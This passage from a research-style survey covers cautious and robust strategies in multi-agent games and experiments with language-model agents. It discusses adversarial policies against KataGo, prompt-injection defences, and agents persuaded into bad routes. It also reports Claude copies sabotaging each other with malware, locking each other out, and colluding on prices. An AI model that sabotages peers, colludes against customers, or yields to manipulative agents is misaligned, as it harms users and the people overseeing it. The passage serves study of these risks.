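min over *c* in {*c*₁, …, *cₖ*} of E[u(*s*, *c*)]

A cautious policy's guarantee is its minimum score over every strategy the counterpart could use. This is either equal to or lower than its worst score against the adversaries trained so far. Training a new adversary can bring that worst score closer to the guarantee, but it cannot show how large the remaining gap is.

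Training against a sample of counterparts can make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors has trained only against counterparts that always play rock or always play paper. It maximizes its worst-case result against those two by playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which earns an average of 1/3 point a round against either. A counterpart that always plays scissors would then win an average of 2/3 point a round from it. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move equally often whatever the sample, would have broken even on average.

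The equilibrium strategy is easy to calculate in this game, but nobody can compute it for Go, so a developer there has to do without its guarantee and rely on a sample of attacks that may not include the next one. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same cycle outside games, where each defence stops particular attacks and then fails against others.

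A developer can at least choose the sample well. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looks for weaknesses in a trained football policy without training an adversary. The method repeatedly alters game situations and keeps those in which the policy does much worse than a reference policy would. It finds many different failures, but only ones that a reference policy avoids.

Training can also leave out strategies that no sensible counterpart would use. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires each adversary to be a best reply to some possible partner, which excludes strictly dominated strategies, such as pure sabotage that also harms the saboteur. This restriction suits games with common interests, but it would leave an agent exposed to an attacker whose real payoffs differ from those in the model, as the neutral agents' payoffs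 did.

### Can other measures narrow the gap?

More search reduces the adversaries' win rates but does not always stop them from winning. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the 2024 experiments, reports that one new adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The win rate of another adversary, trained from an earlier starting point against the nine-round defender, fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary against the undefended KataGo still won most games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. In a few of the positions listed in *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo failed to find the right move even with a billion visits.

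The adversary's moves look foolish to a human expert, but KataGo's estimate of its own chances stays high until the ring is nearly lost, so that estimate doesn't help detect the attack. A separate detector could flag strange play, but an attacker can train against the detector too. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in text given to language-model agents, makes this point about retrained detectors. The strongest defences it tested restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

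Randomising among policies protects an agent when the policies have different weaknesses. The cyclic adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. If a player picked one of the three at random for each game, and KataGo lost 97.3% of the time, the adversary would win about 36% overall. A random mixture is never more exploitable than its policies are on average, because no single reply can do better against any policy than the best reply to that policy. However, an attacker can train against the whole mixture. The human expert also used the cyclic attack to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, so the programs' weaknesses overlap more than the low win rates suggest.

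Frequent updates deny the attacker a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any known attack took little compute. Over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. A developer that sees attacks quickly could therefore keep up with a slow attacker, although the agent may lose heavily before each update. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents revised attacks and defences for simulated robots over eight generations. By the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid-robot trial, the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. An agent that updates on its own games also becomes open to shaping again.

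Combining these measures can make an attack not worth carrying out. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that training a language model jointly with an attacker made adaptive attacks much less successful, but did not stop them all. A limit on total losses, like the security floor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, caps the damage even from an unforeseen attack, provided the counterpart can't return under another name.

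## Caution when both sides gain from cooperation

An attacker gains from the agent's losses, but a partner usually doesn't and may respond to the agent's caution by becoming cautious too. Mutual caution ruins cooperation that both players wanted in some games, but leaves both better off in others.

### How caution in the stag hunt confirms itself

In the stag hunt, an agent with a total-variation radius of δ hunts stag only if *p* − δ ≥ 3/4, where *p* is its estimated probability that the counterpart will hunt stag. If one player fails this test and hunts hare, the other's best reply is also hare, so the more cautious player decides the outcome for both.

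An adaptive counterpart can turn an unfounded fear into a correct one. Suppose each player starts as if it had seen the other hunt stag in 17 of 20 earlier hunts, and adds each new hunt to that record. The agent has a radius of 0.15, so it needs an estimate of at least 0.90 to hunt stag. The counterpart isn't cautious and needs only 0.75.

| Hunt | Agent's estimate | Agent hunts | Counterpart's estimate | Counterpart hunts |
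|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | Hare | 0.850 | Stag |
| 2 | 0.857 | Hare | 0.810 | Stag |
| 3 | 0.864 | Hare | 0.773 | Stag |
| 4 | 0.870 | Hare | 0.739 | Hare |
| 5 | 0.833 | Hare | 0.708 | Hare |
| 10 | 0.690 | Hare | 0.586 | Hare |

The counterpart hunts stag alone three times, earns nothing, and gives up. By the eighth hunt the agent's estimate is 0.741, so it would now hunt hare even with a radius of zero. The agent's own behaviour produced the record that now supports its caution.

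Repairing the damage takes many hunts. If the agent started hunting stag at the tenth hunt, it would have to hunt stag alone 19 times before its counterpart joined in, each time earning 3 less than it would from hare. It would then need 57 shared hunts to recover the loss. The trained shapers described earlier can learn to accept such losses, but an agent that maximises its payoff one hunt at a time will not.

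Three conditions together produce this path:

- the agent's radius is larger than the gap between its estimate and 3/4;
- each player treats the other's past hunts as a sign of what it will do next, and not as a response to its own play;
- the counterpart gives up before its stag hunts have raised the agent's estimate far enough.

With a slightly smaller radius of 0.11, the agent avoids the trap. It needs an estimate of 0.86 to hunt stag, and it reaches that in time to join the counterpart's third stag hunt. But if both players have a radius of 0.15, neither ever hunts stag.

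The payoffs also matter. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies players who sometimes make the wrong move by accident, in a stag hunt where a lone stag hunter still gets 1 and two hare hunters get only 2 each. To hunt stag in this game, a player needs to be only half sure that its partner will too. Mistaking accidents for bad intentions harmed players less here than in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates learning agents in a stag hunt with the same threshold of one half. Most pairings settled on stag and a few on hare.

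### Games in which caution pays both players

Lanzetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in several games, and call it "coordination via robustification". The simplest is a free-rider game in which two players each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. One contribution is enough to complete the project, which gives each player a payoff of 1. Contributing reduces a player's own payoff by 0.4.

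A player who contributes gets 0.6 for certain. A player who doesn't gets 1 if the other contributes and 0 otherwise. If the other contributes with probability *q*, not contributing therefore gives *q* on average. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the two choices, so *q* is 0.6. Each player then gets 0.6 on average, and 16% of the time nobody contributes.

A cautious player allows for the other contributing less often than predicted, so not contributing is worth only *q* − δ in the worst case. The players are now indifferent when *q* = 0.6 + δ. Their average payoff is

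0.6*q* + (1 − *q*)*q* = *q*(1.6 − *q*)

With a radius of 0.2, each player contributes 80% of the time and gets 0.64 on average. The project fails only 4% of the time. Each player loses 0.04 by contributing more than its best estimate justifies, but gains 0.08 from the other's extra contributions.

The inspection game is similar. A worker gets 5 for working, 10 for shirking unnoticed and 0 for shirking under inspection. The employer gets 5 for uninspected work, 0 for inspected work, −5 for shirking it catches and −10 for shirking it misses. In the Nash equilibrium, the worker works half the time and the employer inspects half the time. As the radius grows, the worker works more often for fear of inspection, so the employer can inspect less.

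| Radius | Free-rider game, each player | Inspection game, worker | Inspection game, employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0 |

The last row shows the effect of too much caution. When the radius is above 0.5, the worker always works, but the employer always inspects anyway and loses the 5 it could have had.

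In Lanzetti and colleagues' routing game, two drivers slow each other down when they share a road. Opening a bridge between two routes raises each driver's average travel time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium from 16.7 to 17, an example of the Braess paradox. Moderate caution shortens both drivers' trips, but extreme caution can lengthen them because both drivers may then choose the same route, with a travel time of 19 each.

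Whether caution produces a gain depends on which equilibrium it is compared with. The free-rider game also has two Nash equilibria in which one player always contributes and the other never does. Each gives the players 1.6 in total, while the best robust result in the table gives 1.28. Caution therefore helps players who have no way to agree on who should contribute, but an agreement would help them more.

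The gains can also come at someone else's expense. When Lanzetti and colleagues simulated four firms choosing how much to produce, robustness led all of them to produce less and earn more. With two firms in one market, caution has the same effect as a rise in each firm's cost per unit. Suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units the two firms make. Without caution, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. With a radius of 3, each makes 3 units and earns 18, the most they could earn by colluding, while their customers pay more.

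### Shared rewards and private effort

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) proves two related results for players who share a reward but whose individual payoffs fall with their own effort. The players use the risk-averse quantal response model described earlier, in which τ measures risk aversion and *b* measures imprecision.

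The first theorem covers games where the shared reward depends only on the sum of the players' actions. The reward must be quadratic with a single peak, each player's cost must grow with the square of its own action, and τ must stay below a limit set by the game and by *b*. Under these conditions, exactly one equilibrium gives the players finite risk-adjusted payoffs, and its expected shared reward strictly increases with τ. This remains true if the players have different levels of risk aversion and only one becomes more cautious.

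The theorem concerns the shared reward before the players pay for their effort. In Qu and colleagues' example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance *a*. They lose half the square of the distance by which they miss, and each also pays half the square of its own push. In equilibrium, each robot's average push is

*a* / (3 − τ*b*/2), provided τ < 2/*b*

If *a* is 1, robots with almost no risk aversion push 1/3 each and stop a third of the way short of the target. Each acts as if an adversary were weakening the other's push, so both push harder as τ rises. When τ*b* is 1, they push 0.4 each, and each robot's payoff rises from −0.111 to −0.100. When τ*b* is close to 2, they reach the target but spend so much effort that each gets −0.125. Both do better than they would with almost no risk aversion as long as τ*b* is below about 1.71.

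These payoffs leave out the loss from random variation in the robots' pushes, which is 0.75*b* for each robot. If *b* is 1, this loss is far larger than the gain from caution. But a *b* of 0.01 with a τ of 100 produces the same average pushes and a loss of only 0.0075, so the gain doesn't require large random variation.

### Why fear of withdrawal discourages free-riding

The second theorem measures free-riding by the difference between two players' expected costs of effort. It applies to symmetric two-player games with *n* actions, where both players have the same costs, τ and *b*. No equilibrium has a cost difference greater than *d* if

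τ > 2(*b* log *n* + *v*)*k*² / (*b*²*d*²)

Here *k* is the gap between the highest and lowest costs, and *v* is an upper bound on the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs.

The worst thing a partner can do to a free-rider is stop working, because the free-rider then loses the whole reward. A player who already contributes would lose little, so a risk-averse free-rider starts contributing to protect itself if its partner stops.

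Qu and colleagues illustrate this with the same free-rider game, setting *b* to 0.2. Without risk aversion, the game has two free-riding equilibria, in which one player contributes about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. These disappear once τ exceeds roughly 0.83, and both players then contribute about 60% of the time. The theorem's formula, however, guarantees a cost difference of at most 0.1 only when τ is above 1,200. The theorem shows that enough risk aversion removes free-riding, but its formula is a poor guide to how much is needed.

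Removing free-riding lowers the pair's total payoff in this game, from about 1.38 to 1.20, because the players duplicate each other's work more often. But it helps when players change partners. If we mix players from the free-riding pairs at random, two free-riders sometimes meet and get only 0.27 each, and the overall average is 0.57. Players who all contribute 60% of the time get 0.60 each, however they are paired.

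### Training agents to expect withdrawal

Qu and colleagues turn this idea into a training method called Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO). It extends independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps. SRPO gives each agent an adversary that stands in for its partner and repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its adversary instead of its real partner.
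2. The agent updates its policy to increase its reward.
3. The adversary updates its policy to reduce the agent's reward, but pays the Kullback-Leibler penalty described earlier for departing from the real partner's current policy.

Qu and colleagues prove that a version of the method converges in two-player games with a finite number of actions, if *b* is large enough for the chosen τ. For the same number of interactions, SRPO takes about twice as long to train as IPPO.

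The main test was a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked on a five-by-five grid. Two agents share rewards for picking up onions and putting them in a pot, but each loses reward for its own movements and collisions. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with each method and then tested agents with partners from other pairs, which they call cross-play. In all 30 IPPO pairs, one agent avoided moving and let the other do the work. These agents did badly in cross-play, where two idle agents could be paired. In SRPO pairs, both agents worked. They earned more reward than IPPO pairs in training partnerships, and they did about as well with new partners as with their training partners.

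Qu and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a fixed pool of partners. Their pool held 30 partners, saved at three stages of each of ten training runs. The agent learned to free-ride because the partners were too similar for it to learn anything else. A more varied pool might have worked better.

SRPO also had an advantage in three other games:

- In a game of tag with two chasers, it did slightly worse than IPPO in training but better with new partners and against a new runner.
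- In a simulated warehouse, both methods trained with four robots. When there were ten, IPPO's robots collided more often and SRPO's made more deliveries.
- In a small version of the card game Hanabi, both methods did worse with new partners, but SRPO's scores fell less.

The language-model test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Two models that had been trained separately each answered a problem alone, then revised their answers over two more rounds after reading each other's work. The table shows how often both models ended with the right answer.

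| Qwen models, by parameters | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 billion | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 billion | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 billion | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 billion | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 billion | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 billion | 70.6% | 73.2% |

With an untrained Llama model as partner, SRPO models were themselves 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points more accurate than IPPO models. When only one model started with the right answer, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. SRPO did better in all ten comparisons, but with only one training run per model and method, luck in training could explain some of the smaller gains. The debate task also doesn't penalise a model for its own effort, so it tests whether a model can resist a misleading partner but not whether it will do its share of the work.

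### Whether one player's effort can replace the other's

The stag hunt and the free-rider game give opposite results because the safe action differs. In the free-rider game, a player protects itself by contributing, which also helps its partner, while in the stag hunt it protects itself by hunting hare, which leaves a partner who hunts stag with nothing. Economists call efforts strategic substitutes if more effort by one player makes effort less worthwhile for the other, and strategic complements if it makes effort more worthwhile.

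Le Roux and Kelsey (2015), in *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity*, compare two extreme cases. In a best-shot game, only the highest effort counts, as when one knight slays a dragon for the whole village. In a weakest-link game, only the lowest effort counts, as in the earlier pollution example. Suppose each unit of effort lowers a player's payoff by *c*, and each player gives weight *e* to the worst case, as in the contamination model. In the best-shot game, both players make the highest effort if each has *e* above *c*. In the weakest-link game, both make the lowest effort if either has *e* above 1 − *c*, so one very cautious player is enough to give both a poor result.

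An experiment tested this with 181 people, who chose efforts from 100 to 150 at a cost of 0.5 per unit. Of the 60 who played only against people recruited locally, 65% chose 120 or less in the weakest-link game and 67% chose 130 or more in the best-shot game. Just over half made a higher effort in the best-shot game than in the weakest-link game, while a quarter did the reverse. The direction fits the theory, but aversion to ordinary risk could have the same effect, and the experiment didn't measure it. People who chose 150 in the best-shot game got 75 for certain, but an effort of 100 would have earned them at least 79 on average, given what the others chose.

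Eichberger and Kelsey (2002) argued in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity* that ambiguity can reduce free-riding. Koessler and Pahlke, in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, show that someone who controls what players learn about each other can use this effect. In their model, players get only partial information about how others behave and assume the worst about the rest. Less precise information raises contributions when efforts are substitutes and lowers them when efforts are complements. An operator of many AI agents could therefore raise or lower their contributions by withholding information, depending on the task.

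The distinction also limits what Qu and colleagues' theorems guarantee. The first covers only substitutes, since each robot's push reduces the need for the other's. The second also covers the stag hunt. We can describe that game as one where each player receives 7 if both hunt stag and 3 otherwise, and a player who hunts stag loses 3 from their own payoff. Strong risk aversion then removes unequal effort by making both players hunt hare nearly all the time. The theorem guarantees that the players' efforts will be similar, but both can be low.

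### When only one side is cautious

One-sided caution can be harmful even where mutual caution is beneficial. The table shows the two robots' payoffs, again without random variation. "Cautious" means that τ*b* is 1.

| | First robot's push | Second robot's push | First robot's payoff | Second robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither is cautious** | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.111 | −0.111 |
| **Only the first is cautious** | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.156 | −0.063 |
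| **Both are cautious** | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

The cautious robot pushes harder, and its partner responds by doing less. Each robot does better without caution whether or not the other is cautious, but both do better if both are cautious than if neither is. Two developers choosing between these settings therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They would need an agreement or a common operator to secure the joint gain.

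An exploiter can take more by fixing its effort before the cautious robot responds. If it keeps the same variability but pushes only 0.1 on average, the cautious robot pushes 0.6. The exploiter then gets −0.050 and the cautious robot gets −0.225, which is about twice the cautious robot's loss if neither were cautious.

The damage is more clearly limited in the free-rider game. An agent with a radius above 0.4 always contributes, so an exploiter never has to and gets 1 every time. The agent still gets 0.6, the most it could guarantee itself, but it has no way to make its partner take a turn. SRPO doesn't teach it one, because the adversary in training only tries to lower the agent's reward. The agent learns to cope with a partner that stops contributing, but not how to give that partner a reason to start again.

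## How language-model agents treat other agents in experiments

Apart from the small models trained with ShapeLLM and SRPO, the agents described so far use strategies or learning rules built for a particular game. A language model usually enters a negotiation with only its general training and a prompt. Nobody has specified its beliefs, ambiguity set or decision rule, so researchers have to judge from its behaviour whether it predicts its counterpart, hedges against being wrong, and changes its strategy when the counterpart does.

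### Habit or caution in a game of shared risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in a game about avoiding a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a known probability *p*. If every player contributes a fair share of 20 units, or 2 a round, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so the target is worth reaching only if *p* is above 1/2.

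When six copies of the same model played together, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more. Contributing 20 to avoid a 10% chance of disaster could be a sign of caution, since a very risk-averse player might prefer a certain 20 to a gamble on 40. But when the probability of disaster was zero, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. The other four models still contributed between 18 units (Qwen) and 37 (Grok), which caution can't explain because there was no disaster to prevent.

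Contributing a fair share doesn't protect a player from unreliable partners either. No player can reach the target alone, so if the other five pay nothing, any contribution is wasted. The security strategy is therefore to pay nothing whenever *p* is below 1.

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. They found the best reply by checking every possible sequence of the model's ten moves. The models played the best reply in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the fair share that most models paid anyway.

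That score is a little harsh, because a model that doesn't know its partners follow a script may reasonably pay early on to see how they respond. That reason doesn't apply once the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it. The table gives the average units paid per game before and after that point. The best reply to either kind of partner is to pay nothing.

| Model | Partners pay 4: before | Partners pay 4: after | Partners pay 0: before | Partners pay 0: after |
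|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |

Three models stopped contributing once it was pointless, so they were responding to the history, while Qwen and Grok continued. The prompt listed past contributions but not the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the wasted contributions. Qwen also contributed more when its partners gave nothing than when they were generous, which is the opposite of protecting itself.

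How well a fixed habit works can depend on the setting. Gemini pays exactly its fair share, which is the best a group can do when *p* is above 1/2 and all six players are copies of Gemini. With partners who paid nothing, Gemini lost almost 14 units this way for no benefit. Paying the exact share also left no margin for error. Qwen tends to pay 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, and groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

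A small extra payment in the last round would have saved many of those groups. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and a player thinks one partner will skip the last payment with probability *q*. If the player pays 2 as usual, it keeps 20 − 18*q* on average. If it pays 4, it covers the gap and keeps 18 for certain, so paying extra is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 1/9. But the player would have to allow for a skipped payment after seeing nine rounds of regular ones. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which pays slightly more than its share, absorbed the loss.

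The models' answers to direct questions were better than their play. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked which of two plans had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but in the game they kept paying the same amount.

Part of the problem may be the prompt, which included an instruction that the group "must" reach the target but did not include the player's own goal. With a new prompt in which only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's payment at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the level of risk under the new prompt, paying 7.7 at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at 90%. The tests with scripted partners used the original prompt, so some models might respond better to partners if told what to maximise.

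### Knowing what a counterpart wants

In that game the models had to work out what their partners would do. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents much of this information to see how they would use it. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, each with its own random priorities, negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Payoffs ranged from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

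| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. A seller that ignored the list would probably have done at least as well.

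The informed agents understood their counterparts. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs about the seller were correct. But when agents moved an offer towards what the other side wanted, they seldom gained on their own priorities in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

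The final price followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price. If the opening price caused this, a hostile counterpart could exploit such an agent by opening with an extreme number, without any model of the agent. Cosentino and colleagues had agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Agreements became no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

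Other tests paired unequal or hostile agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures models against an ideal Bayesian negotiator in bargaining over supply contracts. More capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) pits every model against every other as both buyer and seller, because some models induce their opponents to accept losses and a test with a single opponent would miss this. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeats earlier group negotiations with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, and a party did worse when another agent had instructions to target it. These two models are old, but if binding offers are separate from conversation, ordinary code can reject any offer worse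 than no deal, whatever model the agent uses.

### Simulating the counterpart before replying

Such a minimum prevents losses but doesn't help an agent get a good deal. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should adapt during repeated negotiations, because a strategy fixed in advance, such as an equilibrium strategy, can be too conservative. They prove that no single strategy is best against every counterpart. For any strategy, some counterpart limits the agent to at most 1/*m* of the payoff it could have had, where *m* is the number of messages the agent can send. For example, every strategy sends at least one message with a probability of at most 1/*m*, and a counterpart might accept a good deal only after that message.

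This counterpart is so odd that an adaptive agent would do no better against it in a single negotiation. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. In one of the paper's games, an item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63, so a deal creates a gain of 20 to divide. Either side can refuse every offer and leave both with nothing, so no strategy can guarantee more than 0. Every strategy that avoids loss-making deals guarantees 0, so comparing worst cases gives a negotiator a reason to refuse those deals but no way to choose which profitable price to propose.

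Models don't adapt well unaided. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with a full record of earlier rounds, their average results mostly stayed about the same from the first five negotiations to the last five. Liu and colleagues' method adds three steps before each reply:

1. A second model reads the record, summarises how the counterpart behaves, and plays its part.
2. The agent drafts several strategies, usually five, and writes a reply based on each.
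3. It plays each reply through to the end of the negotiation against the imitation, then sends the one with the best result.

One simulation-based method adapts fictitious play, an old learning rule in which a player responds to the average of its counterpart's past behaviour. The researchers tested it on Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the counterpart. It improved results more than any alternative in 11 of 12 comparisons, although some margins were tiny. Letting a model think for longer without the simulation made results worse in four of eight cases.

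The agent predicts its counterpart's responses and adjusts its plan, but it doesn't hedge against wrong predictions. When the response is uncertain, the agent's imitation of the counterpart is prompted to predict one that favours the agent. This optimism encourages bold offers, which is sensible when a failed negotiation means only a missed deal. In a stag hunt where a lone stag hunter loses 100, the same optimism could lead the agent to hunt stag alone and take that loss.

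Errors in the imitation can also add up over the counterpart's turns. Liu and colleagues prove that the simulated value of a strategy is off by at most the sum of the imitation's errors at each turn. With five turns and an error of 5% at each, the estimate could be off by as much as a quarter of the payoff range.

The method beat three kinds of adaptive opponent, but none of them was trained specifically to steer it. The theoretical guarantee for fictitious play covers only external regret, so an opponent that plans ahead could steer the agent, just as it could steer other no-regret learners.

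### Refusing once and giving in later

Hostile agents can also wear down a model through conversation. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) placed 250 agents, all based on the small model Qwen3-4B, on a simplified map of New York. The 150 Blue agents tried to reach assigned destinations without passing billboards. The 100 Red agents tried to talk them into routes that passed billboards, and Blue agents couldn't tell which agents were Red. Over ten generations, both sides trained on examples of good and bad behaviour from the previous generation.

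The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% before training to 57.3% in the tenth generation. The share that visited a billboard was lowest in the eighth generation, at 70.7%. Training did make Blue agents more selective, since they accepted more good advice from each other while still immediately rejecting over 90% of Red suggestions.

An agent that resists most suggestions can still fail often because the suggestions keep coming. If it has a 90% chance of resisting each one independently, it has a 52% chance of giving in at least once in seven. Sinha and colleagues found that 84.6% of the Blue agents that initially refused a Red suggestion were eventually manipulated. Among agents with one Red contact, 56.6% visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those with several.

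These figures probably overstate the effect of persuasion. The measure counts any visit to a billboard, including one that a lost agent might have made without Red's help, and an agent that wanders for longer meets more Red agents and passes more places. Even so, the results suggest that a test of single replies is a poor measure of safety in a long interaction. A limit on each step does not cap the total, as with the poker agent's budget for each hand.

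### Liars, dissenters and rivals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well Claude models judge which agents to believe. A model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The model received no warning about the liar, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions between them. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

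A second test shows that more suspicion does not always help. Four agents each held some facts, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. To choose correctly, the group had to trust a member whose private information contradicted the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or less trusting in general would improve one test's result and worsen the other's. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so its advantage must come from judging whom to trust, not from being more cautious overall.

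The agents were sometimes too suspicious. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the real cause was conflicting instructions, and sabotaged each other's work with increasingly aggressive malware. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

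Copies of the same model can also coordinate too well. Groups of three to eight agents selling the same product agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they didn't, they matched prices to the penny on a public board. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the copies all defected at the same time.

Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't act on that knowledge unless prompted. The car negotiations and the disaster game showed the same gap between knowledge and action. Three research groups found this gap in different settings, so it is unlikely to be the result of one badly designed game.

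It is less clear how far the gap extends to the best current models. Most of the experiments outside Anthropic used small, cheap or older models, and the large differences between Claude versions suggest that such results quickly become outdated. The encounters were also short, from ten rounds in the disaster game to four hours in the rewriting conflict. Scripted scouts and partners let researchers calculate the right answer, but they don't learn from the agent's replies, so a model that does well with them could still lose to a counterpart that learns.

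### What developers tell their models

AI developers' published rules deal mostly with whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source and gives "No Authority" to tool outputs and quoted or untrusted text. A message from another agent that arrives in one of these forms is therefore not a command unless a higher-ranking instruction makes it one. But if an application passes the same message to the model as ordinary user text, the message gets a user's authority.

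Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that when Claude negotiates with another AI on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat them "with suspicion if it becomes clear they are being adversarial". Being a copy of Claude gives an agent no special authority, so a copy that delegates work to others should treat their answers as information, not instructions.

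These are statements of intent. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its document, and Askell and Carlsmith call AI training "still far from perfect". In the rewriting conflict, Claude models acted selfishly and suspiciously, which shows how far they can depart from courtesy under pressure.

Rules about authority also leave much of the problem unsolved, because a Red agent that recommends a quicker street is giving advice, not an order, and the Blue agent still has to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about such information, a skill most models lacked in the scout test. An agent that waits for clear evidence before becoming suspicious may also be too late, since Blue agents that accepted a bad suggestion did so on average 1.35 turns after first meeting a Red agent. Developers can set a firm limit on what a model can lose by trusting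 another agent in the surrounding software, as with the check on loss-making offers.
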